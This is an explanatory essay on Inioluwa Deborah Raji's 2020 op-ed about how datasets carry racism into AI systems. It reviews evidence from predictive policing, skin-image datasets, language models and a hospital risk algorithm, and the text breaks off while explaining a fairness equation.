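# Inioluwa Deborah Raji's op-ed "How our data encodes systematic racism"

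## What does the op-ed argue, and what led Raji to write it?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji published the op-ed "How our data encodes systematic racism" in MIT Technology Review in December 2020. Raji is a Nigerian-Canadian computer scientist who audits AI systems, testing them methodically against stated claims or standards. She argues that the data used in machine learning systems carries racism into them, and that the people who build the systems are responsible.

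The title uses "systematic" where writers on the subject more often use "systemic". Systemic racism is racial disadvantage that institutions produce through their ordinary work, whether or not anyone in them intends it. Similarly, a programmer with no views about race can still build a system that, because of how it learns, treats people differently by race.

### Labels and ground truth

A machine learning system derives its rules from examples. Suppose a company wants a filter that keeps pornography off a website. Its engineers collect many images and label each one "safe" or "unsafe". These labeled images are the training data. The program starts with arbitrary numerical settings, guesses the label for an image, and compares its guess with the engineers' label. If the two differ, a mathematical procedure adjusts the settings slightly to improve the guess. After many such corrections, the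 program, now a trained model, has settled on whatever patterns of color and shape best separate the images labeled safe from those labeled unsafe. The engineers then run it on images they had held back, the test set, and count how often its answers match the labels. The labels they treat as correct in both training and testing are called the ground truth.

Ground truth in this sense is only what somebody wrote down. If the people who labeled both the training and test images tended to mark Black women in swimwear as unsafe and white women in swimwear as safe, a model that copied their habit perfectly would score 100 percent. A model that treated the two groups alike would disagree with some of the test labels and score lower, so the engineers would discard the better model. Collecting more data from the same labelers or scoring each group separately would not expose the fault, because the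 biased model would still match the labels. Somebody has to go outside the dataset, either by having other people label the images again or by finding an independent record to compare them with.

The choice of labels also limits what a system can represent, even before anyone applies them. In a passage on the Rubin Museum's *AI Artwork by K. Whiteford*, a machine learning practitioner imagines a dataset that contains only the faces of middle-aged white actors, each labeled male or female. A system trained on it cannot represent an intersex, trans or nonbinary person, and will work less well on faces unlike those in the dataset. Whoever picks the categories decides who can be represented, and the practitioner concludes that "decision-making power is ultimately what defines ground truth."

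A lopsided test set is a different fault and easier to catch. Brown Alumni Magazine's *Brown Alumni Monthly Looks At Suresh Venkatasubramanian's New Course* (2024) has a simple example, a program that identifies skin cancer without error in white people and never in Black people. If the test consists of 90 pictures of white skin and 10 of Black skin, the program scores 90 percent. The same program would score 50 percent with 50 of each, and 99 percent with 99 pictures of white skin and one of Black skin. The labels are correct in this example, and scoring the two groups separately reveals the failure at once. Raji had spent much of her short career doing that kind of scoring.

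### Raji's work before the op-ed

Raji's interest in the subject began with a filter roughly like the one described above. In 2017, as an intern at Clarifai, an image-recognition startup, she worked on a model to help clients flag images that were "not safe for work". She noticed that it flagged people of color more often than white people. According to Silicon Republic, this happened because the company took its safe examples from stock photographs, which showed predominantly white people, and its unsafe examples from pornography, whose performers were more racially diverse.

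Invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of the training images are safe and half are pornographic, and that 90% of the safe images show a white person, compared with 50% of the pornographic ones. If the rest show people of color, five in six images of people of color are pornographic, compared with a little over a third of the images of white people. Skin color has nothing to do with whether a picture is obscene, but it helps predict the label in this training data, and the correcting procedure tends to make the model use any clue that does. This can happen even if every label is correct. A test set from the same two sources would contain the same pattern, so the model would score higher by using it.

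Raji raised the matter with colleagues. According to TIME's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, she was told that "it's hard enough to get any data" without making the choice of it more complicated. (Clarifai did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.) She came to think that the whole industry worked this way, and found racial disparities in models she trained herself. At the end of 2017 she attended NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and told Silicon Republic that perhaps fewer than 100 of the some 8,000 people there were Black. This is Raji's own recollection and a visual estimate, but it helps explain why she stopped treating the filter as one company's oversight. She left the startup world for research.

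There she worked with Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group concerned with the harms of AI. They audited commercial face analysis software from Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Face++ and Kairos, and found it significantly less accurate for darker-skinned women than for white men. Their 2019 paper, "Actionable Auditing", examined what happens after auditors publish such results and name the companies. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, prepared for a House science committee hearing in June 2019, Buolamwini (2019) credits Raji with "critical input".

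Raji was still an undergraduate for most of this. The CV that Raji publishes has her studying engineering science at the University of Toronto from 2014 to 2019, and holding a run of short posts alongside and after the degree:

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Student researcher, Google AI, paired with its Ethical AI team | June 2018 – November 2019 |
| Research fellow, Partnership on AI | June 2019 – January 2020 |
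| Technology fellow, AI Now Institute, New York University | October 2019 – October 2020 |
| Research fellow, Algorithmic Justice League | October 2020 – September 2021 |
| Research fellow, Mozilla Foundation | 2021 – 2023 |

When the op-ed came out, Raji was at the Algorithmic Justice League, working on ways for people to report harm from algorithms, and was soon to start her Mozilla fellowship. She had seen the problem from inside a startup and a very large company, and from two organizations that study such companies from outside. MIT Technology Review, which published the op-ed, had already named her to its 2020 list of young innovators.

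Two shorter pieces from 2020 are closer to the op-ed than the audits are. Raji published both as sole author in the data science journal *Patterns*. One took lessons for data science from Black female scholars. The other was about reported COVID-19 deaths, and its subtitle refers to "mourning through the distorted lens" of the death data. By then she was writing about how data misrepresents people, in a style unlike that of an engineering paper.

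### The argument

Raji begins with where data comes from. LATR Lab's *Automating Racism*, a short post on the op-ed, summarizes her core argument that where white supremacy is common, the datasets people assemble can perpetuate racist attitudes, and that when an algorithm built on such a dataset supports or guides action, the action perpetuates racist practices too. Racism in people's actions can pass into the records of those actions, then into a model trained on the records, and then into what other people do with the model's output, without anyone along the way having decided that it should.

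Some readers will take Raji's phrase "white supremacy" as deliberate provocation, and others as plain accuracy. Engineers normally say "bias", which in statistics means only an error that leans consistently in one direction, like that of a thermometer that always reads high. White supremacy is a belief about the ranking of human beings, so using the term for a dataset implies that the error has a history and that people put it there. The drawback is that many readers associate the term with avowed extremists, and making the Clarifai filter didn't require any, only engineers who used the pictures that were easiest to get.

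Predictive policing is a better fit, and LATR Lab singles it out as Raji's example. Predictive policing software uses past police records to forecast where crime will occur, or who will be involved, so that officers can go there beforehand. But police records list what the police found, and they find more where they look more. If people in two districts commit the same number of drug offenses, but officers patrol the northern district three times as heavily, they might record 150 offenses in the north and 50 in the south. A model trained on these records will forecast three times as much crime in the north. The forecast will look accurate when its makers check it against the next year's records, because the same patrols produced those records too.

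Recorded offenses are a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. If officers follow the forecast, they will make still more arrests in the north, and those arrests will go into the next round of training data, creating what researchers call a feedback loop. Some of the records also come from police misconduct, a more serious problem than uneven patrols. According to *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Rashida Richardson and colleagues found that nine of the thirteen jurisdictions they reviewed had fed predictive systems with data from periods when they were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing.

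This case also supports the claim about neutrality better than the content filter does. Clarifai could have found more varied stock photographs, but a police department can't switch to a cleaner dataset, because nobody keeps a full record of the offenses that officers never saw. Surveys of victims count some of these offenses, but rarely street by street, and they miss drug sales, which have no victim to survey. Any dataset the developers use will reflect someone's decisions about where to look and what to write down.

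Raji had already been skeptical of synthetic data as a technical way around this. Synthetic data consists of artificial examples that a program generates to fill gaps in a real collection. While at AI Now, she told a reporter that such data can help test an algorithm but is dangerous for training one, because generating it can worsen the biases of whatever it extrapolates from. AI Now Institute's *Fake Data Could Help Solve Machine Learning's Bias Problem* reproduces her answer. She held to the broader point after the op-ed, explaining in a Twitter thread why better data practices and technical rigor cannot simply fix algorithmic bias. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is* summarized the thread in April 2021.

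The op-ed argues that because no dataset is neutral, whoever chooses one can be held responsible for that choice. Raji's colleagues at Clarifai made such a choice when they agreed that more varied pictures would help but said that getting them was too much trouble. The Computer History Museum quotes her telling the industry to stop making the usual excuse that "no one could have seen it coming" after ignoring the people who did. The op-ed ends with strategies for correcting the problem as the use of data to guide decisions spreads.

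### December 2020

Events in 2020 had made this more than a technical subject. In May a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. In *Racism In, Racism Out*, LaRock and Batorsky (2021) discuss the protests alongside the pandemic. By December, the estimated age-adjusted death rates from COVID-19 for Black, Indigenous and Latino Americans were triple those for white and Asian Americans. The protests also drew attention to police use of face recognition. In June IBM left the face recognition business and Amazon suspended sales of its product to police for a year. Raji and Buolamwini's audits had contributed to these decisions, along with much wider public pressure. Raji appeared in a segment about the technology on the radio program Science Friday, in which some experts wanted to end its use entirely.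 AI researchers had also spent part of the summer arguing over remarks by Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, about whether bias comes from data.

Then, in early December, Timnit Gebru left Google. Gebru co-led the company's ethical AI team, which had mentored Raji, and she and Raji had written several papers together. The circumstances of her departure are disputed. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her over a paper that warned of the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. LaRock and Batorsky write that the company forced her to resign, while Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation. MIT Technology Review soon published an article about the paper; Brandeis University's *Tech Policy Resources* dates the article to December 4. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021)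 also opens its first chapter with the affair, under a heading that accuses Google of trying to silence her.

Raji had been making the op-ed's underlying complaint since 2017, and her record explains the piece well enough without assuming that it was a response to either of these events. The events surely affected how people read it, though.

Raji made much of the same case, in a far cooler tone, in "Data and its (dis)contents", a survey she wrote with Amandalynne Paullada, Emily Bender, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna. It began to circulate that same month, December 2020, and came out in *Patterns* in 2021. The survey reviews research on how people design, collect, maintain, distribute and use datasets for computer vision and language processing. It covers more than the op-ed, including the privacy and intellectual property of the people whose words and pictures end up in the data. It traces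 the trouble to the "norms and cultures" of the discipline and recommends more careful practices, attentive to "limitations and societal impact". A colleague could agree with all of that and feel no personal discomfort, which is much harder with the op-ed, where Raji writes of white supremacy and insists that builders are answerable for what they build.

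## Does the evidence support the claim that datasets carry racism into AI systems?

The evidence mostly supports the claim. Researchers have documented racial skews in several kinds of data, and in some cases they have shown that a system reproduces or enlarges them. They have much less often measured how skewed datasets affect people once the systems are in use, and some of the best-known examples concern insult or vulgarity more than race. Predictive policing, Raji's own example, has drawn the most research.

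### Police records

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) compared official findings of police misconduct in thirteen jurisdictions with public information about each one's forecasting software. In nine of them, records from the years of misconduct were "available to train or inform" the software. In the other four, the public evidence was inconclusive.

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* states that the systems in all nine places ingested the data, which is a stronger claim than that the data was available. Richardson and colleagues had strong evidence of ingestion only for Chicago. The police there had used some version of a "Strategic Subject List" since 2012 to rank people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. Most of its inputs were arrest records, so an unlawful arrest could count toward a score just as a lawful one did.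 Federal investigators who examined the department's records from 2011 to 2016 found unconstitutional conduct that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. The list eventually included 398,684 people, and 56 percent of the city's Black men under thirty had a score on it, though not necessarily a high one.

The evidence is weaker for New Orleans and for Maricopa County, Arizona. In New Orleans, city officials' slides listed police reports and field interview cards among the inputs to a system from the data-mining company Palantir. Federal investigators had already found serious distortions in the police department's records. The system mostly picked out young Black men, as the city's officers had, but Richardson and colleagues concede that this match could have other explanations. In Maricopa County, a federal court had found that the sheriff's office illegally stopped Latino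 drivers. The office shared data with neighboring police forces that used predictive software, but there is no evidence that the software used the office's records.

Richardson and colleagues established exposure to tainted data, but they did not compare forecasts made with and without the tainted records, so we can't tell from their work how many patrols those records redirected. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of the predictive policing company PredPol, came a little closer to measuring this. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes how he added crimes to a dataset or removed them, in steps from 2 to 20 percent, to imitate officers who upgrade or downgrade offenses. Adding 10 percent was enough to shift the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation, while removing crimes took a larger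 change to have a similar effect. A little tampering may therefore make little difference, but Brantingham measured the model's parameters, not where the police would go year after year.

### How the loop works

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past patrols left 60 records in one and 40 in the other. If the department sends patrols in proportion to the records, and patrols find crime in proportion to their presence, the next 100 records will on average also split 60 to 40. The first district will then have 120 of 200 records, still 60 percent, so collecting more data this way doesn't correct the error. If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with more records, all 100 new records will come from there. That district's share will rise to 80 percent, and to 87 percent after another 100 records.

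Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a more general version in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They modeled the records as balls in an urn, red for one district and black for the other. Each day, the color of a randomly drawn ball decides where a single officer goes, and the ball is put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color is added. If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance and on the starting numbers of balls (a draw from a beta distribution with those two numbers as its parameters). Starting from 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share averages 60 percent and lands between 50 and 70 percent about 95 times in 100. The crime rate affects only how long the share takes to settle.

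When crime rates differ, the historical bias eventually stops mattering, but the model greatly exaggerates a small real difference. If the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second district ends up with all the patrols, whichever one had more records at the start. The initial bias can still last a long time. With 60 records in the 10 percent district and 40 in the 11 percent district, the totals would draw level only after roughly 6,800 new records, which would take a single officer patrolling daily about 180 years. A large force would get there sooner, but a department could easily retire the software before then.

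Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on figures from Oakland, California, which they took from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac:

| Area of Oakland | Past recorded incidents | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most records | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The first area had 87 times as many records as the randomly chosen one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. Assigning patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 61% of them to the first area and 39% to the other. When the model was trained only on crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area.

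In 2016, Lum and Isaac fed the Oakland drug records into PredPol's published algorithm. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, police who followed its output would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. One weakness is that the estimates of drug use are based on where people live, and officers may find it somewhere else. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from HRDAG, the human rights data group behind the simulation, replies that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is less likely than dealing to happen away from home. It adds that the feedback loop would arise even if the estimates were wrong. That is correct, but it doesn't support the "twice the rate" figure, which depends on the estimates.

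PredPol had a different answer. It said it left out drug offenses and traffic citations, because officers have so much discretion over them, and relied on reports from victims. But Ensign and colleagues found that adding residents' reports reduced the error without removing it, even on the generous assumption that residents report crime accurately. In a simulation of Bogotá that Semsar and colleagues discuss, a model trained only on victims' reports predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was. This error runs in the opposite direction, because a neighborhood that distrusts the police can lose protection when its residents don't call them.

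Ensign and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If officers spend 90 percent of their days in one district, the department should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and only 10 percent of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right split. The remedy assumes that officers record what is actually happening in the district they patrol, so it can't correct for the planted evidence and unlawful arrests that worried Richardson and colleagues.

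### Tests against real policing

The Markup (2021), a news organization that investigates technology, analyzed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol delivered to dozens of US law enforcement agencies. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighborhoods the software targeted and those it did not. Unlike the simulations, this analysis used the software's actual output, but it still doesn't separate bias from real differences in crime. The software could target poor neighborhoods more heavily because more burglaries happen there, and finding out how much of the difference this explains would require a measure of crime independent of the police.

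The main contrary finding comes from a randomized experiment in Los Angeles, in which human analysts chose twenty hot spots on some days and the algorithm chose them on others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two kinds of day. The Markup notes that PredPol's founders did this research, which calls for some caution, though random assignment makes it harder to bias a result. The choice of comparison matters more. If the analysts worked from the same department's records as the algorithm, both methods would have the same skew, and arrests would match whether or not either was fair. The trial is decent evidence that the software did not make arrests more racially lopsided than existing practice during the experiment. It did not test what happens as the software keeps learning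 from its own results.

Semsar and colleagues used real crime records to simulate 300 days of police patrols in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol's method with two versions of hot spots policing, the older and simpler practice of sending officers wherever crime has been densest, under eight combinations of force size, crime type and source of records. PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of the eight, and in five it gave the smallest gap between the average shares of police in Black and white neighborhoods. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighborhoods over time in all eight, compared with six and three for the two hot spots methods. The researchers were also surprised by where patrols shifted. When the model was trained on aggravated assaults, they shifted toward Black neighborhoods, and when it was trained on all recorded crime, they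 mostly shifted toward white ones.

This counts against the view that predictive policing must always concentrate on Black neighborhoods. It counts less against Raji's claim, because the simulation treats the crimes in Baltimore's database as all the crimes that happened, which Semsar and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. The simulation can therefore show what a feedback loop adds to the records, but not what errors they already contained, and federal investigators had found many problems with policing in Baltimore.

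The simulations also assume that patrols find crime without preventing any. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found that the extra police presence reduced serious property crime in a large US jurisdiction that used predictive policing. Crimes that patrols deter never enter the records, so the feedback loop may run more slowly in practice than in the simulations. For predictive policing, then, there is good evidence that the records are skewed and that the mechanism works as Raji describes, but the size of the effect in any actual city remains uncertain.

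### Images

In photo datasets, the problem often starts with the labels. ImageNet is a huge collection of labeled pictures that researchers have used for years to train and compare vision systems. In its "person" category, Crawford, a co-author of the police records study, and Paglen, an artist, found labels for things a photograph can't show. A smiling woman in a bikini was labeled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop", a young man drinking beer "alcoholic", and a child in sunglasses "failure, loser".

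These examples are weaker evidence about race. They show that people built contempt into a dataset, and it may well have fallen unevenly across races, but someone would have to count how often each insult was applied to people of each race to show this. The labels also had limited reach, because most developers used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. Only a few of those are kinds of people, such as scuba divers and baseball players, so a system trained on the subset would not have learned the word "slattern".

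CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels per picture, is a subtler case. A blog post from the IT University of Copenhagen contrasts attributes anyone could agree on, such as wearing glasses, with others in the set, including "attractive", "big nose" and "chubby". A nose is big only compared with an ordinary nose, and the labeler decides what is ordinary. If labelers treat European faces as the standard, they will mark more African faces as departures from it, and a model trained on their labels will reproduce that standard as if it were a fact about faces. A social norm could plausibly enter a system this way, but the list of labels alone can't show how often this happened.

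The numbers are firmer for pictures of skin. Dermatologists commonly sort skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. David Wen of the University of Oxford and colleagues reviewed 21 open-access collections containing 106,950 pictures of skin lesions, the kind developers use to train programs to recognize cancer. The Hospitalist (2021) reported that only 2,436 of the pictures had a recorded skin type. Ten of those showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

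Eleven pictures out of 2,436 is less than half of one percent. Nobody recorded skin type for the other 104,514 pictures in the review. That gap is itself a fault, because a developer can't score a program separately by skin type without those labels. Groh, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, had to add the labels themselves to 16,577 pictures from two dermatology atlases. They too found far more light skin than dark.

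Private data was not much better. A document from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, reproduces the figures for a skin-disease system that its developers described in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. They built the system with some 16,000 cases, of which 46 were of type VI skin, the darkest type. One of the two validation sets they used to check the finished system had a single type VI case and the other had none, so failing on every patient with type VI skin would hardly have changed the test results.

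The shortage of pictures of dark skin makes it likely that dermatology systems are less accurate on it, and also makes this hard to check. In the University of Oxford's account of the review, Wen says that programs trained only on lighter skin "might not be as accurate" on darker skin, and vice versa. Raji and Buolamwini's audits had already found that commercial face analysis made more errors on darker skin.

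### Text

A language model learns without labelers, by predicting the next word in a large amount of existing text. The word the original writer used counts as correct. If writers often follow a mention of Black people with something demeaning, the model scores better when it predicts something demeaning there too.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 study by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, examined an open reconstruction of this collection. An automated tool that scores text for rude or hateful language rated 2.1 percent of the documents toxic. Some of the links had come from Reddit communities that the site's administrators later banned or quarantined.

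The researchers then gave language models the openings of sentences and scored what the models wrote next. They also tried several ways of steering the models toward politeness. Further training on non-toxic text worked better than blocking swearwords. This is some of the most direct evidence that the data was a cause, since changing the data changed the behavior. Even the best methods let some highly toxic text through.

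Toxicity is different from racism, though, and the tool is unreliable on race. The Allen Institute warns that such tools miss subtle offensiveness and wrongly flag inoffensive writing by minority groups. So the 2.1 percent probably leaves out some polite bigotry and includes some harmless posts by Black writers. A developer who used the score to clean a dataset could remove Black people's own writing, which would also skew the data racially.

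A 2019 experiment measured racial bias more directly. Researchers had GPT-2 and an older Google model complete sentences about people from different groups, then used classifiers to judge how favorable each of 3,000 samples was. Both models tended to write more negatively about Black people than about white people, The Register (2019) reported. The Google model, which had learned mostly from news articles, was less biased overall. That fits the idea that the source of the text matters, but the models also differed in design and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

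Later models give far more careful answers when asked about race directly. In a study published in *Nature* in August 2024, researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models with African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. According to Live Science's *AI models believe racist stereotypes about African Americans*, the models used words such as "brilliant" when asked directly about African Americans. When given only the dialect, they associated its speakers with negative stereotypes older than the civil rights movement.

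This is a limited improvement. GPT-2 would produce open abuse, and GPT-4 mostly would not. But a user who writes to a model in African American English seldom states their race first, so the hidden bias may matter more in practice, for example when an employer uses a model to judge a written application. The hidden bias is also harder to trace. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so researchers who find a prejudice in its answers can only infer that it came from the training text. Later training by human raters could also have introduced the prejudice or only hidden it. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, and the 2024 results can't show how much of the dialect bias its newer models share.

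## Does the argument about neutrality, accuracy and responsibility hold?

The argument mostly holds, but the claim that no data is neutral is too general to be much use by itself. It is hard to deny, because someone always decides what to record and how. But if it made every dataset equally suspect, Raji's former colleagues at Clarifai would have had no reason to look for better pictures. A developer needs to know what is wrong with a particular dataset, because different faults need different fixes.

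### Samples, labels and unjust facts

The simplest fault is a sample that leaves people out, like the collections of skin photographs with almost no dark skin. Adding data from the missing groups fixes this, though a sample that matches the population may not be enough. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) gives the example of a face dataset that matches the makeup of the UK. Most of the faces would be white, so a system trained on them would work better on white faces. A developer who wants equal accuracy may have to give small groups a larger share of the dataset than they have of the population.

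Flawed labels are a harder problem because more records of the same kind repeat the flaw, as when a dataset uses arrests to measure crime. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) notes that people often blame raw data for a model's biases, although several studies have found bias in how researchers categorized or labeled the data.

Accurate records can also reflect injustice. Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints a 2020 *Nature* article in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss a lender who judges applicants by past repayment. If employers discriminate against disabled people, more disabled borrowers will miss payments, and the record of those missed payments will be correct. Kusner and Loftus suggest modeling the causes to estimate what repayment would have been without the discrimination. But the lender needs the money back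 from actual borrowers, so someone still has to decide who bears the cost.

In *The Perspective of Software Professionals on Algorithmic Racism* (2023), 44 percent of the professionals surveyed named more diverse datasets as the most important remedy. More diverse data would help with the skin photographs, but not with the arrests or the loans.

### The health-care algorithm

Many US hospitals use software to choose patients for extra help, such as more time with nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used program at a large academic hospital, using records from 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3 percent for the extra help. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white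 patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

The software did not use race. Its developers trained it to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as difficulty getting to a clinic and relations between patients and doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

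The cost figures were accurate records of spending in an unequal system. They became a bad label only when the developers used them to stand for medical need. To see how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's records, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest:

| What the model learned to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
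|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, if the disparity were removed. The researchers got that figure from a simulation, not by training a model on a new label. They replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. To do this, they used data on how ill everyone had turned out to be, which no developer has in advance. The 46.5 percent therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a better model would probably not reach it.

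The manufacturer reproduced the finding on 3.7 million of its own patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined illness with cost. With the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients at the same risk score. The new label cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

The new label isn't neutral either. A chronic condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor will look healthier than they are. That is no reason to go back to cost, because one dataset can still be better than another for a stated purpose. Developers can sometimes find out which is better before they build anything large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing the least biased of the same three labels, using the records of only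 1,024 patients.

### The dispute over Yann LeCun's remark

In June 2020 AI researchers argued publicly about how much of the problem comes from data. A team at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that takes a blurred photograph and generates a sharp face that would match the photograph if blurred. Somebody gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes LeCun's explanation that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." LeCun wrote that the system had learned from mainly pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

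Timnit Gebru, then at Google, answered that harm from machine learning can't be just a matter of dataset bias, and that many scholars had tried to explain this. In his defense, quoted by Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient, LeCun said that he had not written "*only* when data is biased" and was talking about one program.

LeCun had a reasonable case about that program. When PULSE's creators retrained it on more diverse pictures, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. But the data was not the whole cause. The artist Mario Klingemann searched the same image generator's possible faces in a different way and got more nonwhite results from the same blurred image of Obama. TWIML's *Bias in AI*, which accompanied a podcast interview with Raji, reasonably concludes that a designer who ignores a skew in the data has made a design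 decision.

Other critics looked beyond PULSE. David Ha, a research scientist at Google, pointed out that researchers measure progress on biased test datasets, so the biases also shape the methods they develop. Retraining a model on unbiased data doesn't undo that. In a tutorial that VentureBeat quotes, Gebru argued that fairness is also about society, and asked computer vision researchers to look at how people use their technology to marginalize others. A face recognition system that worked equally well on everyone could still help a government track a persecuted minority.

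Raji told The Verge that failing to test PULSE on people of color was negligent. She also objected to LeCun's suggestion that bias is more serious for engineers with products than for researchers, arguing that research sets the norms engineers follow. LeCun denied hinting otherwise. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, warns that AI developers can use talk of biased data to place the problem outside their own work. LeCun's contrast between products and papers came close to doing this because it moved most of the duty of care from researchers to engineers.

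LeCun apologized for how he had communicated, and he left Twitter. He and Raji may mostly agree about neutrality itself. In 2025 he told an audience at the University of Pennsylvania that nobody can eliminate bias from an AI system (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2025).

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Developers who accept that their data is skewed may still hesitate to correct for it because they expect a fairer system to be less accurate. Experiments usually find this trade-off, but *How to be fair?* (2024) calls it false because researchers measure accuracy against labels they already assume to be biased. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) gives the example of creditworthy loan applicants whom someone deliberately labeled as likely defaulters.

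*ABCFair* (2024) tested the idea on school performance data that had two sets of labels, one biased and one unbiased. The researchers trained all the models on the biased labels. The fairer models were less accurate when scored against those labels but more accurate when scored against the unbiased ones. The methods that had seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy did worse on the unbiased labels.

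Similarly, of the hospital models, the one trained on cost does better at predicting cost but worse at predicting illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which re-examines the case, describes the switch to a more direct measure of need as a gain in both accuracy and equity.

When the labels are sound, though, a fairness rule can reduce accuracy. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and knows exactly who will repay, 60 in one group and 40 in the other. The lender can approve those 100 people and make no mistakes. If a rule requires equal approval rates and the lender approves 50 from each group, it turns away 10 people who would have repaid and lends to 10 who won't. Accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent, and no other equal approval rate does better. A different fairness rule, that the lender approve the same share of good borrowers in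 each group, would not reduce accuracy here.

Whether a 10-point loss is worth accepting depends partly on why the groups differ. If people missed payments because employers discriminated against them, a government might reasonably accept some bad loans to keep that discrimination from harming them further, but it should know how much it is giving up.

Developers seldom know how reliable their labels are. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes correcting the bias by giving some training examples more weight than others, but it assumes that whoever assigned the labels was trying to be accurate. Deliberately falsified labels would violate that assumption. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that researchers in the field commonly acknowledge in their papers that their labels may be biased but rarely measure by how much. Without that measurement, a developer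 can't show whether the trade-off is real or a myth.

### When base rates differ

People often confuse this trade-off with a mathematical result about conflicts between one kind of fairness and another. That conflict came to attention through COMPAS, a program that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 ProPublica, a news organization, found that the program wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that owned it, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both could be right, and an equation that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 explains why:

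FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high risk.

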